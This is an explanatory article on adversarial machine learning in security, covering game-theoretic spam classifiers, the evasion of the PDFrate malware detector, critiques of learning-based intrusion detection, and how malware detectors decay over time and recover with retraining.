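Each of these classifiers is designed for one kind of adversary, but a spam filter faces many. Kantarcioglu and colleagues point out that some spammers want people to read their messages and others only want to flood the network. Some can corrupt the training data, while others alter only the messages they send. Likewise, one malware writer may encode the data inside a program, and another may scramble the order in which its instructions run. A single limit has to be loose enough for the most aggressive adversary, and the Webspam results show that a loose limit can make a classifier perform worse.

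The 2012 SVM paper ended by proposing a group of classifiers, each trained for a different set of attacks. Zhou and Kantarcioglu developed this idea in 2016 as a nested Stackelberg game, which Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi describe as two levels of games in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*.

At the lower level, the data miner plays a separate game against each kind of attack, moving first as in Brückner and Scheffer's game. Solving each game produces a classifier prepared for that attack.

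At the upper level, the data miner has this set of classifiers and doesn't know which type of adversary will turn up. It chooses a mixed strategy, a probability $p_i$ of using each classifier $i$. In the standard form of such a game, the data miner looks for the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_k\pi_k\sum_i p_i\,R_k\bigl(i,\,a_k(p)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the chance of facing type $k$, $a_k(p)$ is that type's best attack, and $R_k$ is the data miner's payoff when classifier $i$ meets that attack. The adversaries know the probabilities but not which classifier will judge a particular item.

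A made-up example shows how mixing classifiers can help. Suppose classifier A catches every spam message disguised with added words but only 40% of those disguised with misspellings, while classifier B catches 50% of the first kind and 90% of the second. If the data miner always uses A, spammers use misspellings and the filter catches 40% of their messages. If it always uses B, they add words and the filter catches 50%. If it uses A for 40% of messages and B for the rest, the filter catches 70% whichever disguise they choose.

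Finding the best probabilities is computationally hard in general, but in 2008 Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues published an efficient method for similar games between security patrols and criminals. Zhou and colleagues call the mixed strategy "quite effective" and argue that it makes attacks harder to design because the adversary never has complete information about the classifier it will face.

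Unlike the adversarial SVM, the nested game requires payoffs, and the data miner must also estimate how common each type of adversary is. The theory assumes rational opponents, as Zhou and colleagues concede. A data miner who sticks to the equilibrium strategy misses the chance to exploit the mistakes of opponents who play badly. Zhou and colleagues still consider that strategy safer unless there is good evidence that the opponent is weak.

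The order of moves also matters when there are several attackers. In simulations that Xi presents, each attacker moved malicious items towards the centre of the normal data, and the defender set a boundary around the region it would accept. The defender set a smaller boundary and faced stronger attacks when it moved first than when it moved second. A data miner who commits in advance, as in the nested game, may therefore have to reject more legitimate items.

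Xi and her colleagues used the same kind of wall for cases where labelled examples are scarce. Their algorithm clusters network connections and accepts only connections well inside a normal cluster. They tested it on a 1999 collection of network traffic in which around 40% of the records were intrusions, labelling just 100 records in each run. Nearly 90% of the records inside the walls were normal, compared with about 60% in the whole collection. An operator who trusted everything inside the walls would still let in many intrusions.

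### Is a random choice better than a vote?

A set of classifiers helps only if an attack on one of them fails against the others. If the attack also works against the others, researchers call it transferable. Many assume that attacks on deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, usually transfer. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) disputes this, arguing that how well an attack transfers depends heavily on how much the adversary can alter the item.

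Xi's slides report results for this line of work on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and gave the adversary full knowledge of one. A single network classified none of the attacked images correctly, and retraining on earlier attack images didn't help because the adversary could compute new ones. Accuracy was 86.3% when the defender picked one of the ten networks at random for each image, and 99.1% when all ten voted.

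Voting therefore beat random choice by a wide margin in this test, because the other nine networks outnumber the compromised one in a vote. A random pick lands on the compromised network one time in ten, which accounts for most of the errors. Random choice is also weak when the adversary needs only one success. If one classifier in ten passes a malicious file, an attacker who can submit it ten times will get it through about two times in three. A spammer who sends millions of messages cares about the average, so the nested game's reasoning suits spam better than it suits a single break-in.

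The vote loses much of its advantage if the adversary knows all ten networks and can design an attack against the whole group, although such an attack has to alter the image more. To counter this, Xi proposes combining the two methods by training 100 networks and drawing ten at random for each new image, so the adversary can't be sure which ten to prepare for.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to spam and malware. Attacks on images make changes too small for people to notice, but Xi points out that attacks in cybersecurity may produce items very different from anything in the original data. If larger changes transfer more easily, as argued in the 2018 paper, malware altered to evade one detector is more likely to evade the others.

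The basic approach of 2012 has lasted better than the particular models. Adversarial training, now a common defence for deep networks, also fits the classifier to withstand the worst alteration within a set limit. Unlike with the 2012 models, no formula gives the worst attack on a deep network, so the data miner has to search for it at each step and may miss it. Bayesian Stackelberg games with several adversaries still appeared in work on deep networks in 2024, and Kantarcioglu was still arguing for using several models in 2025.

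## 2016 to 2026: evasion in practice, testing and retraining

In October 2016, Kantarcioglu and Xi gave a three-hour tutorial on this research at ACM CCS, a major computer security conference, in Vienna. It was for anyone who wanted to apply data mining to security and knew some basic statistics. They divided it into 45 minutes on theory, 45 on techniques such as the adversarial SVM, and 90 on applications and practical tools.

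Their main message, which came from the 2011 paper, was that a classifier's early accuracy is a poor guide to its long-term performance, even if the data miner keeps adjusting it. One of their examples was phone malware that captures private calls. If the malware randomises how much data it sends, a detector that relies on data volume can quickly get worse.

### How PDFrate failed

The tutorial's main case was PDFrate, an online service that Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou introduced in 2012 to check PDF files for malware. It measures 202 attributes of a file's metadata and structure, such as the length of the author's name and the number of fonts. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, uses these attributes to produce a score estimating how likely the file is to be malicious. Kantarcioglu and colleagues cite a reported accuracy above 99% and a false positive rate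 below 0.2%.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) tested PDFrate against an attacker with limited knowledge. They could calculate 135 of its attributes and change 68, about half of which they could only increase. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, 97 of which PDFrate scored at 100%. They then made the files look more like harmless documents by adding dummy content that PDF readers ignore, and used a separate analysis service to check that the files were still malicious.

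When they used only their knowledge of the attributes, their better attack cut the median score to about 33%. Knowing the training data and the algorithm as well lowered it only a little further, to about 28%, so keeping those secret would have given PDFrate little protection. In five of their six attacks, at least three-quarters of the files scored below 50%. Unlike Lowd and Meek's spammer, who needed thousands of test messages, they prepared the files without trying them on PDFrate first.

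Smutz and Stavrou had expected attackers to evade PDFrate by altering a few of the most informative attributes, so they proposed adding examples of this attack to the training data. When Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this defence, it worked against the expected attack, but accuracy against their own attack was below 10%. Training on their own attack instead restored the protection. They also found that the expected attack hardly worked on real files, partly because they could change only five of the ten most informative attributes.

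The adversarial SVM avoids this mistake because its training accounts for every change within a limit, though the data miner still has to guess the limit. Šrndić and Laskov suggested related methods that spread the weight over many attributes, as well as combinations of different classifiers, but tested neither. PDFrate already combined 1,000 trees, but they drew on the same attributes and training data, so a file that fooled one was likely to fool many others.

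Šrndić and Laskov mostly blamed the choice of attributes. Many of PDFrate's attributes, such as a missing author name or an unusual number of fonts, are side effects of how people usually make malicious files, and the harmful code works without them. They suggested using attributes that reflect the harmful code itself, such as short sequences of bytes.

Their study covered only one research system and 100 files, and the attackers already knew most of the attributes. Kantarcioglu and Xi add in their slides that PDFrate was not retrained periodically. The case therefore shows how easily attackers can evade a classifier that nobody updates, but not how much regular updates would have helped.

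### Is machine learning suited to intrusion detection?

The tutorial ended with a broader criticism from *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson. Some intrusion detectors look for precise descriptions of known attacks. Others learn what normal activity looks like and flag deviations, which in principle lets them catch new attacks. Sommer and Paxson asked why organisations so rarely used the second kind.

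They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at spotting something new. Errors are also unusually harmful. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, a detector that checks a million legitimate connections a day raises 2,000 false alarms, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. The analyst may learn from an alarm only that a connection is unusual, not whether or why it is dangerous. Normal traffic varies so much that it is hard to define, and researchers have few realistic datasets for evaluating a detector.

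Kantarcioglu and Xi answered only some of these familiar complaints. They said that the difficulty of finding training data free of attacks should not, in theory, be a problem with enough data, and that techniques more resistant to evasion by attackers now existed. They also listed the costs of errors, the difficulty of interpreting results, the diversity of traffic and the problems of evaluation, but offered no solutions.

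The reply about training data is weaker than it sounds. It draws on a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which the tutorial had covered earlier. If a data miner wants an error rate below $\varepsilon$, the share $\beta$ of training examples that an adversary controls must satisfy

$$\beta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A data miner can achieve an error rate of 1% only if the adversary controls less than about 0.99% of the examples, however much data or computing power the miner has. More data help only if the adversary's share shrinks as the dataset grows, and an attacker who can easily generate traffic may be able to prevent that. Even an error rate of 1% would be far too high for most networks.

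The reply about evasion is also only partly convincing, because the 2012 experiments used simulated attacks, with spam emails and web pages as data. The tutorial's closing advice was to understand what the system is doing. That would have helped with PDFrate, because anyone who examined its attributes closely could have asked which ones an attacker could change.

### From better attributes to several models

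In their 2017 essay, Kantarcioglu and colleagues recommended starting with useful attributes that are hard for an attacker to modify. They expected attackers to keep finding new strategies and data miners to keep updating their models, and left open whether a "silver-bullet solution" could end this cycle. In 2018 Kantarcioglu published a textbook, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with Yevgeniy Vorobeychik. Vorobeychik's earlier work with Li had shown how using fewer attributes can help a spammer.

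In their 2019 survey, Zhou and colleagues write that a resilient classifier should have at least one of three properties: attributes that are hard to change, a conservative boundary, or some randomness in its decisions. They class periodic retraining as a conservative approach but consider it rather passive, and unsuitable where a defender has to act before an attack. They also warn against fitting the training data too closely, because attackers can use any malware that slips through as a model for disguising the rest.

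The survey's advice on choosing attributes simplifies the 2011 results. It describes the best set as the one with the highest penalties, but the 2011 simulations had shown that penalties alone are a poor guide to which set is best.

By 2025 the emphasis had moved from designing a single classifier to managing several. In his talk *No One Machine Learning Model to Rule Them All*, given at Virginia Tech on 10 October, Kantarcioglu (2025) argued that one large model is a poor fit where data and computing power are scarce, such as on small devices in the field. He proposed training several models, choosing among them according to the available resources, and updating them continuously. The nested game of 2016 also used several classifiers, but they were chosen at random to make the choice harder for the adversary to predict.

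A paper he co-authored the following year, *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues, 2026), tests part of this idea. It presents SCAL, a system that splits a large classification problem into smaller ones. SCAL sorts network packets into types of traffic, including various attacks. It builds a separate compression model for each type and records how well each model compresses a given packet. SCAL uses these measurements as a fingerprint to group closely related types, such as different denial-of-service attacks. One classifier then assigns each new packet to a group, and a decision tree trained for that group picks the exact type.

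They compared SCAL with several other methods on four datasets. The table shows the results for SCAL and a random forest, which was the best single model overall. The F1 score combines the share of a class's items that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | F1, random forest | F1, SCAL | Size, random forest | Size, SCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
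| UNSW-NB15 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 86 MB | 2.5 MB |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.701 | 0.735 | 5,258 MB | 125 MB |
| IoT | 0.859 | 0.860 | 47 MB | 0.18 MB |
| VNAT | 0.730 | 0.770 | 1,236 MB | 15 MB |

The gains in F1 are modest overall, though much larger for some rare attacks. On UNSW-NB15, results improved by about 40% for two attack types. On VNAT, another single model, XGBoost, scored 0.774, slightly better than SCAL. Grouping the types at random gave lower scores than SCAL's grouping on all four datasets, but only by 0.01 on CIC-IDS2017.

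On three of the four datasets, SCAL was 34 to 82 times smaller than the forest, an impressive reduction. The largest figure in the paper, 257 times, comes from the IoT dataset, where SCAL found no useful way to divide the traffic and so trained a single model. That figure compares a small decision tree with a whole forest, so it owes little to splitting the problem.

Zhou and colleagues tested robustness with an attack that alters random subsets of the numerical inputs. F1 scores dropped significantly for every classifier, and SCAL did as well as or better than the others. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited because they tried only one attack. They also did not report whether the altered packets would still work on a network, or test how SCAL performs when its models are updated over time.

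Smaller trees might help with Sommer and Paxson's complaint that results are hard to interpret. Even SCAL's trees could contain hundreds of thousands of nodes, so the researchers pruned them. On CIC-IDS2017, pruning left a tree of 177 nodes with no loss of accuracy, but the F1 score fell because the pruned tree was worse at recognising rare types of traffic. Those may be the types a security analyst needs to see.

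### Do researchers test attacks fairly?

Sommer and Paxson's concern about evaluation also applies to research on attacks. Kantarcioglu co-authored a large study of this problem for graph neural networks, which classify items, such as accounts in a payment network, partly by their connections. An attacker can try to change an account's classification by adding or removing a few connections.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six datasets, covering both evasion and poisoning. They tuned each model before attacking it, as a real operator would, and used the same data splits for every model. In one case, tuning alone changed an attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

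The choice of targets in earlier studies also tended to make models look more vulnerable than they are. These studies usually attacked 40 items per test, chosen at random or by how confident the model was about them. This left out many items with a large number of connections, which are harder to attack. On three of the datasets, attacks succeeded against only 5% to 28% of the best-connected items, even without any defence.

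Ngo and colleagues also included a deliberately simple attack that uses only basic information about the items to choose which connections to change. Against undefended models on the same three datasets, it was the least effective of the seven attacks. Against defended models, it was the most successful in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. These results cast doubt on how much the more sophisticated methods add once a defence is in place.

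A perfect score can mislead too. The defence GNNGuard reduced the success rate of every attack on the Chameleon dataset to zero by removing all the connections in the graph. This gave the attacker nothing to exploit, but it also meant the model had no connections to learn from. The free-range SVM's constant accuracy on Webspam was misleading in a similar way.

The benchmark compares existing methods more fairly, but its graphs consist mostly of research papers and web pages, so its results may not carry over to fraud or malware. It also leaves out attacks tailored to each defence, on the grounds that neither side usually knows the other's method in practice. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the results for defences do not meet the 2011 standard of equilibrium performance.

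### How quickly detectors decay, and what retraining restores

Both the 2011 game and the 2025 proposal depend on regular updates. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured how detectors perform without them. They collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, omitting 2015, and trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

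| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Legitimate apps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Within about three years, the detector was missing half of all malware. Its false positive rate fell, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked apps would not have noticed the problem. But results varied widely from year to year, and these data do not distinguish deliberate evasion from ordinary changes in how people write apps.

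Retraining can restore much of the lost performance, and it may not require labelling every new file. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) used 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018. They trained a random forest on the first month and tested it on each later month, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. Without retraining, its average F1 was 66.3. Monthly retraining with every new file labelled raised this to 91.4. When experts labelled only the 10% of files with the least certain predictions, F1 was still about 90.

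This partly answers Li and Vorobeychik's objection that labelling makes repeated retraining expensive. With 1% of files labelled, the best method reached 78.3, well above the result without retraining but far below the result with full labelling. When the detector labelled new files itself, without an expert, it did worse than with no retraining because it trained on its own labelling errors.

Some of the improvement probably comes from having more data, since the detector without retraining was trained on only one month of files. The gain was smaller on Android, where the initial training set covered several years. A random forest's F1 was 78.1 without retraining, 84.5 with 10% of the labels, and 86.1 with full labelling.

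Retraining less often might save further effort. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* reports that retraining only when the data had changed noticeably was nearly as accurate as retraining on every new batch. The evidence is weaker because the classifiers had to distinguish malware families from each other, not malware from legitimate software, and the researchers tuned them on the test data.

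*REPLICANT* (2026) tested retraining against new malware and deliberate evasion over three years. A detector with no updates or special defences scored 26.7 on a summary measure of F1 over time, and attackers with full knowledge of it succeeded 99.9% of the time. Retraining on selected new files raised the score to 49.8. Training on disguised malware cut the attackers' success rate to 0.1%, but when the researchers then updated this hardened detector with ordinary new files, the rate rose to 19.4%.

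Including both new files and disguised malware in each round of retraining gave the best compromise, with a score of 49.0 and an attacker success rate of 0.6%. The attackers in this test followed fixed policies, and attackers who adapted to each update might do better.
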